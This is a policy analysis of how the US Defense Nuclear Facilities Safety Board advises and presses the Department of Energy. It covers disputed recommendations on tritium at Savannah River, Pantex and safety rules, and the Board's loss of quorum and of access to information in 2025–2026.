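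The Board's cost comparison was weaker than it looked, because its $17 million paid for advice and the Commission's larger budget would have paid for licensing and enforcement. Its argument about technical limits was stronger. By 2013 a formal consent agreement required the department to remove the Hanford sludge, and the sludge was still there fourteen years after the first promised date. An enforceable order cannot repair a melter or make Congress provide money. The rags at Los Alamos are better evidence for enforcement. The laboratory could have treated each can in days but left most of them on the floor for years. An inspector with the power to stop work in that room might well have had it cleared before a can leaked.

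The Board sought to have safety duties written into the department's contracts. Recommendation 95-2, issued in October 1995, led the department to adopt a common system in which contractors analyse the hazards of a job and agree controls before starting it. By late 1999 the department had signed more than 100 agreements that bound contractors to specific safety terms. These gave some of the Board's advice legal force, although the department had to enforce it. Results varied. In 2004 the Board complained that the system was failing to control work properly at Hanford's waste tanks, where a worker had received an excessive radiation dose.

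### The Los Alamos transport plan

Unanalysed accidents, such as the crash off a cliff road, prompted the January 2024 recommendation, which covered the department's rules as well as the laboratory's safety document. The Board included the rules partly because it feared that Los Alamos or other sites could slip back into producing inadequate documents, according to extracts posted by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (*DNFSB Recommendation February 8, 2024*, 2024).

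The Secretary asked for 45 more days to reply, according to DNFSB voting records, and then accepted. The department issued its plan on 7 October 2024, more than eight months after the recommendation, and promised six deliverables. In August 2025 it sent the Board a report on how far the problem extended. It had also started work on another deliverable, but it had paused all writing and revision of its safety standards and directives to address executive orders from the President. The pause was also delaying the 2020 recommendation on safety rules.

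The department passed the first two tests but, at the end of September 2025, was about to miss the one-year limit for completing the work. Nobody had rejected the recommendation, but a presidential order on a different subject had stopped part of the work. The department's report to Congress does not indicate whether the laboratory has now analysed a crash off the cliff.

### What the Board changed by letter

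In fiscal 2025 the Board made no recommendations, but the department answered 181 of its requests for information with more than 3,000 documents. Officials also held 12 meetings or briefings with the Board and completed responses to 13 reporting requirements. These figures don't measure whether the answers changed anything, which depends on the individual case.

The Board can also prompt changes without a recommendation or an implementation plan. In August 2024 it wrote to the Secretary about lithium-ion batteries in the backup power supply of the Device Assembly Facility, a nuclear weapons building in Nevada. In December, in response to one of the Board's concerns, the department formally declared that the building's safety analysis might be inadequate. An interim safeguard changed how people ran the building, and it was still in place at the end of September 2025 while engineers continued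 their analysis.

At the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, the Board warned in 2021 that disused equipment containing leftover uranium could cause a chain reaction. The department says that the plant has been permanently isolating such equipment in response, including five more systems in fiscal 2025. After the Board sent a letter questioning the assumption that workers would notice a leak and escape in time, the designers of the planned plutonium plant at Savannah River added local alarms and improved the gloveboxes and fire suppression. The Board praised the new controls in May 2025. The department does not say that the letter prompted them, though the timing suggests it may have.

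All three accounts come from the department's report to Congress. The department has an interest in showing that it fixes problems, but little reason to give the Board too much credit. No one has counted how many safety improvements began with the Board's letters and how many with its recommendations. But the Board now issues few recommendations and many letters, so letters probably account for most of its influence.

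The Board's reporting requirements are also easier to dismiss than its recommendations. In June 2025 the Board asked about worn hoists that serve as escape routes at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste store in New Mexico. Officials agreed that the hoists were unreliable but denied that they were unsafe, though contractors repaired one of the shafts that September. In another letter, the Board asked when older nuclear buildings would move to a stricter 2014 method of safety analysis. The department met the reporting requirement by answering that it had no overall schedule and considered the older methods acceptable.

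## What happened when the Energy Department refused

The department accepted the Board's recommendations for two decades before the Board began to need the part of its procedure that deals with refusals. Several disputes since 2010 have been about how the department answered a recommendation. In one, over tritium, the department rejected the recommendation twice. In others, it accepted only part of the recommendation, or accepted all of it on terms that left out much of what the Board wanted, and the two sides sometimes disagreed about whether the response counted as an acceptance.

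### A limit or a guideline

Recommendation 2010-1, of October 2010, concerned the radiation dose of 25 rem that the department uses as a benchmark throughout its safety analyses. Contractors estimate the dose a person at the edge of a site would receive in a severe accident if no safeguard worked, and compare it with 25 rem to decide whether the building needs safety equipment of the highest grade. At a few existing buildings, including the plutonium building at Los Alamos, the dose in some accidents could exceed 25 rem even with the safeguards working.

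The Board wanted the department to affirm that safeguards must keep the dose below that figure, and to draw up a plan for each building where they did not. It also wanted the department to make the standard for these analyses part of its binding nuclear safety rule. At the time, the standard was a "safe harbor", meaning one acceptable way to comply.

Energy Secretary Steven Chu accepted the recommendation in part in February 2011. In his letter, which the Department of Energy (2011) reprinted with its final decision, he argued that training, disciplined operations and several layers of controls already protected the public adequately at the buildings above 25 rem. He would not promise to put the standard into the rule, because the department wanted to stay free to improve it. On a related request, he objected that agreeing would "predetermine a specific outcome" of a revision in progress.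 He also thought the Board was asking for numerical risk calculations, which the department did not use for such decisions.

The Board reaffirmed its recommendation on 27 April 2011. It explained that it was not demanding numerical risk calculations, and that procedures could count as safeguards alongside equipment. Chu replied 30 days later. He welcomed the clarification, which cleared up a misunderstanding, but kept his February answer as the final decision. The department published that decision on 28 June.

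The Board obtained a better standard when the department issued the revision in 2014, but the department did not generally require its use and still accepted the older version in 2025.

The Board took a strict view of what counted as a rejection. In a parallel dispute about waste tanks at Hanford, it classed two of the department's answers as rejections although officials had not refused. On one point, they had not decided whether a computer model needed checking against tests at nearly full scale.

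### A disputed acceptance at Pantex

The Pantex Plant in Texas is the only American site that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2019) addressed accidents that the plant's controls did not adequately cover, including those in which a technician falls while working. The Board also objected that safety conditions attached to the plant's approvals had remained unresolved for years.

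The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation on 16 April 2019, adding that Pantex already had processes to protect workers and the public. It sent its implementation plan in July. DNFSB (2019) replied that the department had accepted the recommendation in its April letter, but that the plan's terms "in fact reject significant parts of the Recommendation". The department had until late September to accept or reject the recommendation, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019). On 23 September the department answered that it had already accepted it.

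A Secretary who accepts a recommendation and then plans to do less avoids the consequences that Congress attached to refusal, and never has to face a reaffirmation or explain the decision to the six committees.

The Board kept writing and raised the matter at a public meeting in December 2019. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019) reported that McConnell, an NNSA official who had spent 12 years on the Board's staff, called the plan "a good-faith effort" and promised a revision. The new plan arrived in June 2020, and the Board found that it addressed the concerns.

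According to DNFSB's *34th Annual Report to Congress* (2024), the plant then replaced wood-framed false ceilings in the cells where technicians work on nuclear explosives. It also corrected errors in its fire protection calculations and changed its purchasing requirements for vacuum chamber oil because of a fire risk. In January 2024, NNSA reported that all 69 planned actions were complete, and the Board closed the recommendation a year later. The Board's persistence delayed the plan by about a year but probably made it considerably better.

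### The tritium refusal

DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (June 2019) warned that a fire, an explosion or a falling crane at the buildings where Savannah River processes tritium for nuclear weapons could spread tritium across the site and overwhelm the emergency services. Tritium gas can burn, ordinary filters do not stop it, and the oxide it forms can deliver a large dose quickly. The Board feared that a significant number of people could get radiation sickness or die. It asked for immediate measures to reduce the possible doses, permanent controls, and a check on whether the site could find and treat the victims.

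Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, the head of NNSA, rejected the entire recommendation on the Secretary's behalf in a letter on 10 September 2019. In an enclosure, the Department of Energy explained that the alarming figures came from deliberately pessimistic calculations, which assumed that all the tritium in every building escaped within 20 minutes and that nobody acted to reduce their exposure. Even then, the calculated dose to the public stayed below the department's guideline.

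Her other main reason was that the Board's recommendation would duplicate existing work. The site had already reduced the amount of tritium in its buildings. It was finishing a new safety analysis, pursuing 19 commitments to reduce doses to workers, and running about 50 emergency drills a year. NNSA also planned to replace the oldest building. Gordon-Hagerty argued that further actions in response to the Board would take effort away from this work.

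Workers would receive the highest doses, so the dispute raised the question of whether the Board's remit covered them. The two agencies had argued about this since May 2018, when the department issued an order restricting its dealings with the Board. Leone (2020), in *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle*, reported that the Board feared the department had refused because most of the potential victims were its own employees and contractors. The department denied this. The current statute expressly includes the health and safety of employees and contractors in the Board's mission.

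The Board reaffirmed the recommendation on 5 December. It acknowledged that the department's projects were aimed at the right problems but doubted that they would ever "fully address the high consequences to workers". In its later report to Congress, *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Supporting Reasoning*, the department complained that the Board had offered no new substantive information. Gordon-Hagerty gave the final refusal on 3 January 2020, one day before the 30-day limit expired.

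The law requires the Secretary to publish the decision and its reasoning in the Federal Register. More than five months later, the department published NNSA's *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020), which announced a report on the decision.

### What happened to the promised work

The Board returned to Savannah River in May 2023, after telling the Secretary that it wanted to discuss progress on the rejected recommendation. By then it could compare Gordon-Hagerty's reasons with what had happened since. In an October letter, DNFSB (2023) reported only "limited improvements" and said the main upgrades were scheduled for between 2031 and 2043. The site had approved and run only one drill scenario before August 2023. It could still have held the 50 drills a year cited earlier by repeating that scenario, but the Board concluded that the programme could not prepare workers for a major accident.

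NNSA had also put the replacement building on hold. The Department of Energy explained in March 2024 that it was moving the money and staff to three higher-priority weapons projects, and that the new building would probably open in 2035. In 2019 NNSA expected to approve the new safety analysis that year. It approved a revised version in December 2023.

The October letter turned the rejected recommendation into a reporting requirement. The department had to report within six months and then every year, listing its planned upgrades in order of priority, with their funding and dates. The table below combines its first two reports. The costs are the site's rough estimates, which NNSA had not reviewed.

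| Proposed upgrade | Estimated cost | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---:|---|
| New exhaust stack for the main processing building | $150–250 million | Dropped |
| Earthquake-resistant fire suppression in two buildings | $105–165 million | Under study, with a provisional date of 2037 |
| Earthquake-resistant tritium containment in the main processing building | $10–15 million | In design, with a provisional date of 2033 |
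| Similar containment for a second process in that building | $12–17 million | Paused, with a provisional date of 2035 |
| Similar containment in the tritium extraction building | $12–17 million | Dropped |

Some improvements happened despite the refusal. The Department of Energy reported that the new safety analysis took effect in October 2024. The analysis came with formal safety requirements for a fire damper in the tritium vault, fire barriers, limits on combustible material, heavy lifts and the movement of vehicle barriers. The site also filled every vacancy in its emergency team. It held a mass-casualty drill in May 2024, but the simulated casualties did not exceed what local responders could handle, so the drill did not test the Board's main concern.

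Little of this can be credited to the Board's recommendation. NNSA had ordered the work on worker doses in 2017, and the vault's fire damper was already in the draft analysis when Gordon-Hagerty refused. But the Board had been raising these hazards for more than a decade, so its earlier letters may have encouraged the work that made its recommendation look duplicative.

The Board conceded in 2023 that there was no simple solution short of a new tritium complex, and that the department might never get the calculated doses to workers below 100 rem, roughly the level at which radiation sickness begins. This supports the department's view that the hazard was hard to remove, but not its confidence that existing plans would deal with it soon.

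### The dispute over the safety rules

Recommendation 2020-1 was about the department's nuclear safety rule, which Chu had declined to write the standard into. In August 2018 the department proposed changes that it said would make the rule more efficient. It wanted to remove the specific definitions of the hazard categories that determine each building's safety requirements, and to stop requiring federal officials to approve yearly updates to each building's safety analysis.

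The DNFSB argued in *Recommendation 2020-01* (2020) that these changes would weaken the rule just as the buildings were wearing out. The department planned to keep using two uranium buildings more than 50 years old for several more decades. Postponed maintenance across its operational buildings had grown by 25 per cent between 2013 and 2017, to $5.9 billion. The rule did not require contractors to check that fire walls and similar structures still worked. The DNFSB warned that risks could build up unnoticed without yearly approval.

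The Board also found gaps in the existing rule, which left much of the detail to optional guides. One guide allowed contractors hours or days, but not weeks, to confirm that a safety analysis might be wrong. Some took longer, which delayed the precautions that should follow. Others allowed themselves a "grace period" to correct a breach of their safety limits without declaring it, a problem the Board had raised in the Pantex recommendation. When safety equipment failed, some contractors only had to submit a "recovery plan" with no completion date.

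The Board therefore asked the department to make key guidance binding and to create a formal process for upgrading old buildings. It wanted the yearly submissions and approvals to continue while the department investigated why they were causing problems. It also wanted the rule to require defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure could release radioactive material.

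The department had seen a draft in October 2019. It knew that its written comments would become public and did not want to disclose its thinking on an unfinished rule, so it left that out and offered the Board a briefing instead. On ageing buildings, it replied that its existing requirements applied whatever a building's age.

Secretary Dan Brouillette accepted the recommendation in part on 11 June 2020 and rejected the claim that the changes would weaken safety. The duty to reply did not stop the department from issuing the final rule, which ended yearly approval, on 19 October, before the Board had reaffirmed its recommendation. When the Board revised and reaffirmed the recommendation on 1 June 2021, it dropped its request to keep the yearly system and asked instead for "timely periodic" federal reviews and an independent study of what had gone wrong with the old process.

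Brouillette's successor, Jennifer Granholm, gave the final decision on 8 September 2021. The Department of Energy's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2021) lists all 13 of the Board's revised requests as accepted. But Granholm held that the new rule provided adequate protection. She agreed to analyse whether the rule needed changing, but said that the department "cannot commit to a specific outcome in a future rulemaking", because federal rulemaking law did not allow it. The department agreed to the independent study while denying that the old process had revealed a safety problem. On several other requests, it promised to evaluate the best approach.

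### Nearly three years from draft to plan

The table below compares this dispute with the schedule set by statute. The dates come mainly from the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements*, an online list of the correspondence.

| Step | Time allowed | Time taken | Date completed |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Department comments on the draft | 61 days, including an extension | 62 days | 17 December 2019 |
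| Board publishes the recommendation | No deadline | 87 days | 13 March 2020 |
| Secretary replies | 90 days, including an extension | 90 days | 11 June 2020 |
| Board reaffirms and revises | No deadline | 355 days | 1 June 2021 |
| Secretary makes a final decision | 30 days | 99 days | 8 September 2021 |
| Department publishes the decision | No deadline | 72 days | 19 November 2021 |
| Department sends its plan | 135 days, including an extension | 220 days | 27 June 2022 |

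The whole process took 985 days. The basic calendar allows 195 for a contested recommendation if the Board acts immediately at each of its steps. The department missed the deadline for the final decision by more than two months and the deadline for the plan by almost three, and faced no consequences. In August 2021 it told the Board that it needed more time for the decision, although the law provides no extension at that stage. But the Board caused the longest delay, which gave the department time to finish the rule.

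In 2011 and 2020, by contrast, the department gave its final answers within 30 days. Both times it repeated an earlier position, which takes less work than agreeing on what to promise.

The department's answer changed more in label than in substance under the new administration. Brouillette had accepted the recommendation only in part. Granholm accepted it, but she was answering a revised version, and both defended the rule as adequate. Her main reservation closely resembled Chu's ten years earlier. Chu had declined to commit himself to a change in the same rule and called his answer a partial acceptance, whereas Granholm called hers an acceptance. Officials under both parties were reluctant to be bound, since Chu and Granholm served Democratic presidents and Brouillette and Gordon-Hagerty served a Republican one.

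Granholm's acceptance did lead to a plan. The department completed its analysis of possible rule changes in March 2023. A year later, the Board told Congress that the department's response was positive overall, but doubted that its work on ageing buildings would bring the necessary improvements. The department considers the plan's work on ageing buildings complete. By the end of September 2025, it had put a joint workshop on ageing buildings on hold, and three deliverables on other subjects were late.

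### The price of saying no

The campaign group SRS Watch called the tritium refusal "unprecedented" in *An Ominous Sign for Safety at DOE Sites* (2019), and the Department had never completely rejected a recommendation before. Trade journalists followed the dispute into the next summer, but the general audience for such documents is small. In 2023, the Board counted 1,615 visits to recommendations on its website and 7,890 visits to its letters. Visits to letters were about four times the previous year's figure.

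Congress's visible response was also slight. Lawmakers received the department's report, but Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor pointed out that they could not make the department accept a recommendation it had rejected. DNFSB's published chronology of the dispute lists no congressional hearing, though it might have omitted one. Congress did strengthen the Board's right of access in 2019, but the argument over access had begun with the department's 2018 order. NNSA later delayed the building on which its refusal relied, which suggests that the refusal had created little political pressure to finish it.

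The refusal mainly meant more time and paperwork for the department: letters, a public meeting, a Board visit and the yearly reports. It also produced a written list of the department's promises. In its October 2023 letter to the department, the Board quoted the final refusal and listed the projects that had stalled.

The department had a reasonable case on cost. The exhaust stack might have cost $250 million, and engineers concluded that it would not reduce doses to workers if an earthquake caused a fire throughout the building. In 2021, Granholm wrote that the department probably could not fund every upgrade to its old buildings in any one budget. The Board must consider whether its advice is affordable, but it does not have to choose between funding a tritium building and funding a plutonium plant.

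The argument about duplication was weaker. If the work was already under way, accepting the recommendation would have added little except a formal plan and a duty to explain delays to Congress. By refusing, the department avoided both for nearly four years, until the Board used its reporting requirement to obtain part of them.

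## How the nuclear board lost its members and its access

The department's third report on the Savannah River tritium buildings was due on 4 April 2026 but still had not arrived in July, when the Board reported to Congress (DNFSB, 2026). By then the Board had one member instead of five and could no longer make recommendations. Officials were also shutting its staff out of meetings the staff had attended for years. The Board had fought the department over access once before, between 2018 and 2022, and had largely won.

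### A divided Board

In June 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, wrote privately to the White House to propose abolishing or shrinking it. The Center for Public Integrity made the letter public that October in *GOP chair of nuclear safety agency secretly urges Trump to abolish it* (2017). According to Oak Ridge Today's *Report chair nuclear safety board proposes eliminating* (2017), Sullivan thought the Board now had only marginal value and imposed unnecessary costs because the department had since set up its own Office of Enterprise Assessments to check safety. But that office is part of the department it inspects. The other members opposed the proposal, and it went no further.

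Sullivan also objected to how much the Board published. In 2015 a local newspaper reported the Board staff's concerns about uranium processing at Y-12 before the department had spoken to the state's members of Congress. Sullivan later told ProPublica that people who see everything may draw inaccurate conclusions. In autumn 2017 Frank Klotz, an energy under secretary, asked the Board to stop posting its weekly site reports online. He argued that they might discourage workers from raising problems, although the reports name no workers. The Center for Public Integrity's *Energy undersecretary wants nuclear safety reports hidden from public* described a proposal by Bruce Hamilton, another Republican member, to have staff brief members orally instead. The Board did not adopt the idea.

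Sullivan stepped down in February 2018. The Center for Public Integrity's *Chairman nuclear weapons oversight agency steps down amid internal turmoil* (2018) linked the departure to disputes over the abolition proposal and Sullivan's management. Two outside reviews examined the agency later that year. The Board had commissioned one, the National Academy of Public Administration's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018), and the inspector general it shares with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote the other. According to GAO, both reviews attributed the agency's troubles mainly to hostility among its members. Staff and members had lost confidence in each other. The agency's score for employee engagement and satisfaction was about 39 out of 100 in 2017 but recovered to 70 by 2024.

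These quarrels probably also reduced the Board's influence. In September 2017 it withdrew a long-standing recommendation on emergency safety. It had concluded that the department neither understood the problems nor intended to fix them, but once the recommendation was withdrawn, the department no longer had to respond to it.

### Order 140.1

In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which set new rules for dealing with the Board. Crosscut's *Trump limits access of board overseeing safety at Hanford site* (2019) described the order's three main restrictions: the department could decide which facilities the Board could examine, the Board had no access to draft documents or internal meetings, and employees and contractors needed the department's permission to speak to the Board's staff.

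ProPublica's *Nuclear safety board slams Energy Department plan to weaken oversight* (2018) reports that, according to the Board's technical staff, the restriction on facilities would have removed the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant from the Board's oversight. An NNSA official replied that members would keep some access to lower-hazard buildings. Board members considered this unacceptable because half of their 41 technical reports had dealt explicitly with worker safety, and an accident can injure people inside a building without harming anyone off-site. In 2012, for example, the Board had urged the Energy Department to decontaminate a Savannah River building where a fire could expose more than 1,000 workers to extreme doses of radiation.

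The department said that the order would save money and would not stop the Board from doing its job. David Jonas, a former general counsel to both NNSA and the Board, pointed out that the law overrides a departmental order. But he expected the order to help officials resist requests, which would slow the flow of information. A site manager would probably follow an order from headquarters even if a visiting engineer cited the law.

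In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the department also cut the list of incidents that laboratories must enter in a database the Board used. The Board's right of access was little help with incidents that went unrecorded. Los Alamos's reports fell from about 8.6 incidents a month to about 4.3 after the new rules took effect that autumn, which probably reflects the narrower rules more than safer work. The Board objected in May 2017, in a letter that Sullivan signed after voting against it, and Energy Secretary Rick Perry declined to change the rules.

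The Board voted to hold up to three public hearings on the order. Hamilton, by then acting chairman, was the only member to vote against them. Officials testified, but the members still feared losing access, Defense Daily reported in *Federal safety board details fears lost access nuclear weapons sites*.

### What Congress changed

In December 2019 Congress amended the Board's founding law and rejected most of the order's restrictions. The amendments required "prompt and unfettered access" to buildings in every hazard category, including the lower-hazard ones. The Secretary could now deny information only if the person asking lacked a security clearance or a need to know, not because of the building or subject involved. The ban on publishing protected information now expressly covers "deliberative process information", which would serve little purpose if the department could withhold all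 such information from the Board.

The department replaced the order with a revised version, Order 140.1A. In October 2020 Congress's auditors reported on the original order. According to the Board, the auditors found that the order had wrongly let the department decide what access was appropriate. They also concluded that the Board had been entitled to draft and deliberative material even before the amendments.

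The two agencies still read the revised order differently, so the House Appropriations Committee directed them to put in writing how they would work together. They signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 February 2022 and a supplementary agreement that June. These covered access to sites, people, records, meetings and electronic systems, and the Board's part in revising safety rules. The agreements seemed to work. Exchange Monitor reported that the department had refused no requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022. Summers (2025), writing to Congress as the Board's acting chairman, reported no denials for the first half of 2025, although the Board had already lost its quorum and the administration had changed.

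The duty to reply contributed little to the Board's success in this first dispute. The department answered the Board's objections but kept its own order in place, and Congress then changed the law.

### How the seats emptied

GAO found that the Board last had all five members in 2017. It first lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Biden, and regained it in July 2024 when Patricia Lee joined. The Board lost its quorum again on 31 January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired.

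Appointments are slow. Lee and the other member then in office, Thomas Summers, each waited more than a year between nomination and confirmation. Each five-year term starts when the previous one expires, even if the seat is empty, so Lee had lost nearly two years of hers by the time she took office, and she cannot serve a second term.

One of Congress's 2019 amendments made the shortage worse by barring members from staying on after their terms expired, unless their departure would leave the Board without a quorum. The National Academy of Public Administration had advised the Board to refresh its membership after the quarrels of 2018. The exception can keep a third member in office but not a second, because a two-member Board already lacks a quorum. Summers therefore had to leave when his term ended on 18 October 2025. Everyone who had been on the Board during the 2018 review had already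 gone.

According to Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*, the White House told the *Seattle Times* before the partial government shutdown that autumn that it was interviewing possible nominees. Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025) reported that the Board had sent the White House a list of names. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) criticized the White House for still not having nominated enough members. The President appoints both the Energy Secretary and the Board's members, so a president who would rather not hear from the Board can leave its seats empty without removing anyone.

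### When the power to recommend ended

An exception in the law lets the Board make recommendations without a quorum, as it did in January 2024, when it had only two members and issued a recommendation on transport at Los Alamos. Malone, drawing on GAO's report, wrote that the Board would lose this power in January 2026, a year after it lost its quorum, but the text of the statute suggests an earlier date.

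The one-year exception ran to 31 January 2026. But the chair needs an "eligible member" to concur in a recommendation or a new investigation, and DNFSB's copy of the statute defines that as a member "other than the Chairperson". Lee could concur while Summers was acting chairman. After Summers left, nobody remained to concur with Lee, so in practice the power to recommend lapsed on 18 October 2025.

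Until January, the Senate could have restored the Board's power to make recommendations by confirming one new member. Since then the Board has needed two, because it must have a full quorum of three. Summers and Lee could have made a recommendation together for about seven months in 2025, but they made none.

Eight days before Summers left, the Board published a review of the plutonium building at Los Alamos. It found that the department was putting new production capability ahead of safety improvements, and that parts of the safety case relied on assumptions nobody could verify. Because the Board issued these findings in a review rather than a recommendation, the Secretary did not have to accept or reject them. An earlier Board might have made them a recommendation.

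The status of the Board's other powers is less clear. The exception lets the chair exercise them "in consultation with an eligible member", and there has been no such member since October. The American Nuclear Society reported that before leaving, Summers delegated some authorities to senior staff, including the authority to issue reporting requirements. The Board maintains that its delegations are lawful. The statute lets the chair delegate various functions, most of them administrative, but does not expressly mention reporting requirements, so a Secretary would have some grounds to contest a requirement issued by staff.

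Some career officials argued that the department need not answer certain requests because the Board had no quorum, though a year earlier officials had assured GAO that the Board's condition did not affect their daily dealings with it. DNFSB (2026) replied in a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright on 29 April 2026 that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The statute supports the Board's position, since its section on cooperation does not mention a quorum. The officials' argument is weakest for demands made when the Board still had a quorum. One of these was for a report on preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions, which the Board had required every year since 2022, and the department missed its January 2026 deadline.

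### From delay to refusal

The trouble began with delays. In a report to Congress on 6 January 2026, Lee (2026) wrote that several answers to the Board were overdue, although the Secretary had not formally denied it anything. In one case, the Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at a planned underground laboratory for nuclear weapons experiments. NNSA's own experts had concluded that exempting the laboratory from certain fire and safety requirements was not technically justifiable, but NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption while the Board was still waiting.

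In late January NNSA began to withdraw access that the Board's staff had long had, often without telling them. On 10 March two senior officials, Greg Sosson of the site cleanup office and James McConnell of NNSA, sent a memorandum to the department's field office managers. McConnell, a former member of the Board's staff, had promised a better plan for Pantex in 2019.

The memorandum told managers not to give the Board drafts of safety standards or "executive deliberative information", and described the safety of nuclear weapons as outside the Board's authority. Managers who thought a request might exceed the Board's powers were to refer it to headquarters and the lawyers, without committing resources or providing information. The memorandum would override any existing orders that conflicted with it until the department updated them.

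The department explicitly denied eight requests in the first half of 2026, according to the Board's July report. Four of the denials came after the Board complained to Wright in April.

| What the Board's staff sought | Response or reason |
|---|---|
| A regular NNSA call with its sites about safety and operations | Only for NNSA and its contractors; the staff received the slides |
| Reports by two senior managers in Nevada | Supplied with material on other kinds of facility blacked out |
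| A schedule of safety analysis work in Nevada | Supplied with similar redactions |
| Weekly highlights from Y-12 | Deliberative or "pre-decisional" |
| Planning meetings on site infrastructure | Pre-decisional, and largely about buildings outside the Board's remit |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex | For internal purposes only |
| Council meetings on nuclear weapons experiments | Not invited, after an internal review |
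| The schedule of those experiments | Beyond the Board's mission |

Some of these losses are minor. An engineer who misses a conference call can probably learn much of what matters from the slides. Losing access to the technical reviews of the Pantex exemptions is more serious, because without them the Board cannot judge whether NNSA had good reasons to permanently excuse parts of the plant from the rules.

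The eight denials do not include the review the Board complained about most, which concerned the electrical testers that technicians at Pantex use while they assemble and take apart nuclear explosives. The testers confirm that some of the weapon's safety components work, but a faulty tester could send stray electricity into the explosive device. The Board's staff asked for 33 documents and held two meetings with NNSA and its contractors in January and February. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, NNSA paused its help while it considered whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction. NNSA had announced no conclusion by July, so the Board counted this as a "constructive" denial, meaning a delay so long that it amounted to a refusal.

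The Board's April letter gave Wright 30 days to explain how the department would address these issues or to formally decide on each request. Wright did not answer. In July the Board called the restrictions the most significant in its history. During those six months the department had responded to three reporting requirements, compared with 13 in all of fiscal 2025. It had met none of the due or overdue commitments in its implementation plans.

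The most important of those commitments was a new nuclear safety order. Secretary Granholm had accepted the 2020 recommendation on safety rules in full, and the plan for carrying it out made the order due in December 2024. The order would turn vague requirements into clear ones, and experts from industry, the department and the Board had already helped to draft it. In May 2025, the department had told the Board that it could not say when it would finish the order.

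### The department's case

The department set out its side most fully in the March memorandum. It acknowledged that it must cooperate fully with whatever the law authorises the Board to do. But field offices had complained that the Board's staff sometimes sought more access than the law allowed, and the department argued that it also had to protect its own independence and the President's confidential deliberations. It correctly noted that the Board's staff cannot order changes to operations on the spot.

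Sosson gave a more conciliatory account in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a presentation on 30 April, saying that the department tracks and responds to the Board's requests and typically provides more than 3,000 documents a year. That may well be true, but the total doesn't show how important the missing documents are. Sosson also listed the Savannah River tritium buildings among the continuing safety priorities, when the department's report on them was already 26 days late. In July the department did not immediately respond to questions from Exchange Monitor for its article *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog* (2026).

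The department's best argument is that the Board's authority covers only defence nuclear facilities, as the statute defines them, and a Nevada manager's report may discuss other buildings too. The department could also argue that nobody on the Board's staff "needs" such material for their duties, which is one of the two permitted grounds for denial. But the statute requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", which leaves that judgement to the Board. If the department could decide where the Board's jurisdiction ends, it would regain much of the control that Congress took away in 2019.

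The department's other arguments are weaker. The department refuses drafts on the ground that the Board may review only standards that currently apply. But the 2019 clause on deliberative information was written on the assumption that the Board would see such material, and the department accepted this in Order 140.1A and the 2022 memorandum. The law does exclude the safety of nuclear weapons from the Board's functions, but not the information about them that the Board needs for its other work. That work has long included checking how technicians at Pantex handle a nuclear explosive. On 18 March the Board's lawyer put these objections to the department's lawyers and asked for a meeting, but six weeks later had received neither an answer nor a date.

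The department benefits from not answering, because the Secretary must explain a formal denial to Congress but perhaps not a request headquarters is still "reviewing". In April, the Board asked Wright for formal decisions, partly so that it could describe the department's position accurately to Congress.

### New safety rules and an absent reviewer

Meanwhile, the department was rewriting its safety rules. Reviewing those rules is the first function the law gives the Board, and the 2022 memorandum set out how the Board would comment on changes. By March 2026, according to the Board, the department had stopped using its established system for collecting such comments. The Board's staff had asked in December for a list of regulations the department might allow to expire, and for draft changes to its rule on protecting workers from radiation. The department never sent the list, and in May it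 issued a rule adding expiry provisions to several regulations. The Board was still waiting for the radiation drafts in July.

On 13 August 2026 the department announced "Project Velocity", which revised 46 of the operating directives that govern its laboratories, weapons plants and site operations, and cancelled four others. The department describes the change as a move from checking procedures to holding contractors accountable for performance. Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur fear that it weakens safety protections and ends standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. If they are right about the reporting, the Board will have fewer reports to review, even where it keeps its access.

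There is little evidence yet about the effect on safety. In October 2025 Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told the *Seattle Times* that GAO had seen no sign of safety eroding since the Board lost its quorum, though that was before the denials began. In June 2026 a fire broke out in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, at the Los Alamos plutonium building. The Board called it the fourth preventable glovebox fire there since 2023 (Horwath, 2026, *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*). Most gloveboxes in the building lack the automatic fire suppression they should have. Some of these fires may have happened before the Board lost its quorum, so they are poor evidence that the loss made the site more dangerous. The Board's statement does show that its staff can still find and publicise problems.

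### Who can make the department answer

In 2018 the Board had four members, who could call officials to a public hearing. Part of its complaint was that the law was too loose, and Congress tightened it within 20 months. In 2026 the law already favoured the Board on most of the disputed points, but there was nobody to enforce it, and the department restricted the Board's access anyway.

The Board can do little. It could try a subpoena, but only the chair or a member the chair has designated can sign one. The American Nuclear Society described Lee as acting chair when Summers left, but she signs her letters as "Board Member", so a subpoena she signed may be open to challenge. She does not threaten a subpoena in her letters to Wright and Congress. In April, the Board's staff and officials from its inspector general's office raised the denials with the department's lawyer in Nevada, according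 to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The Board's July report shows that NNSA was still denying requests about Nevada in June.

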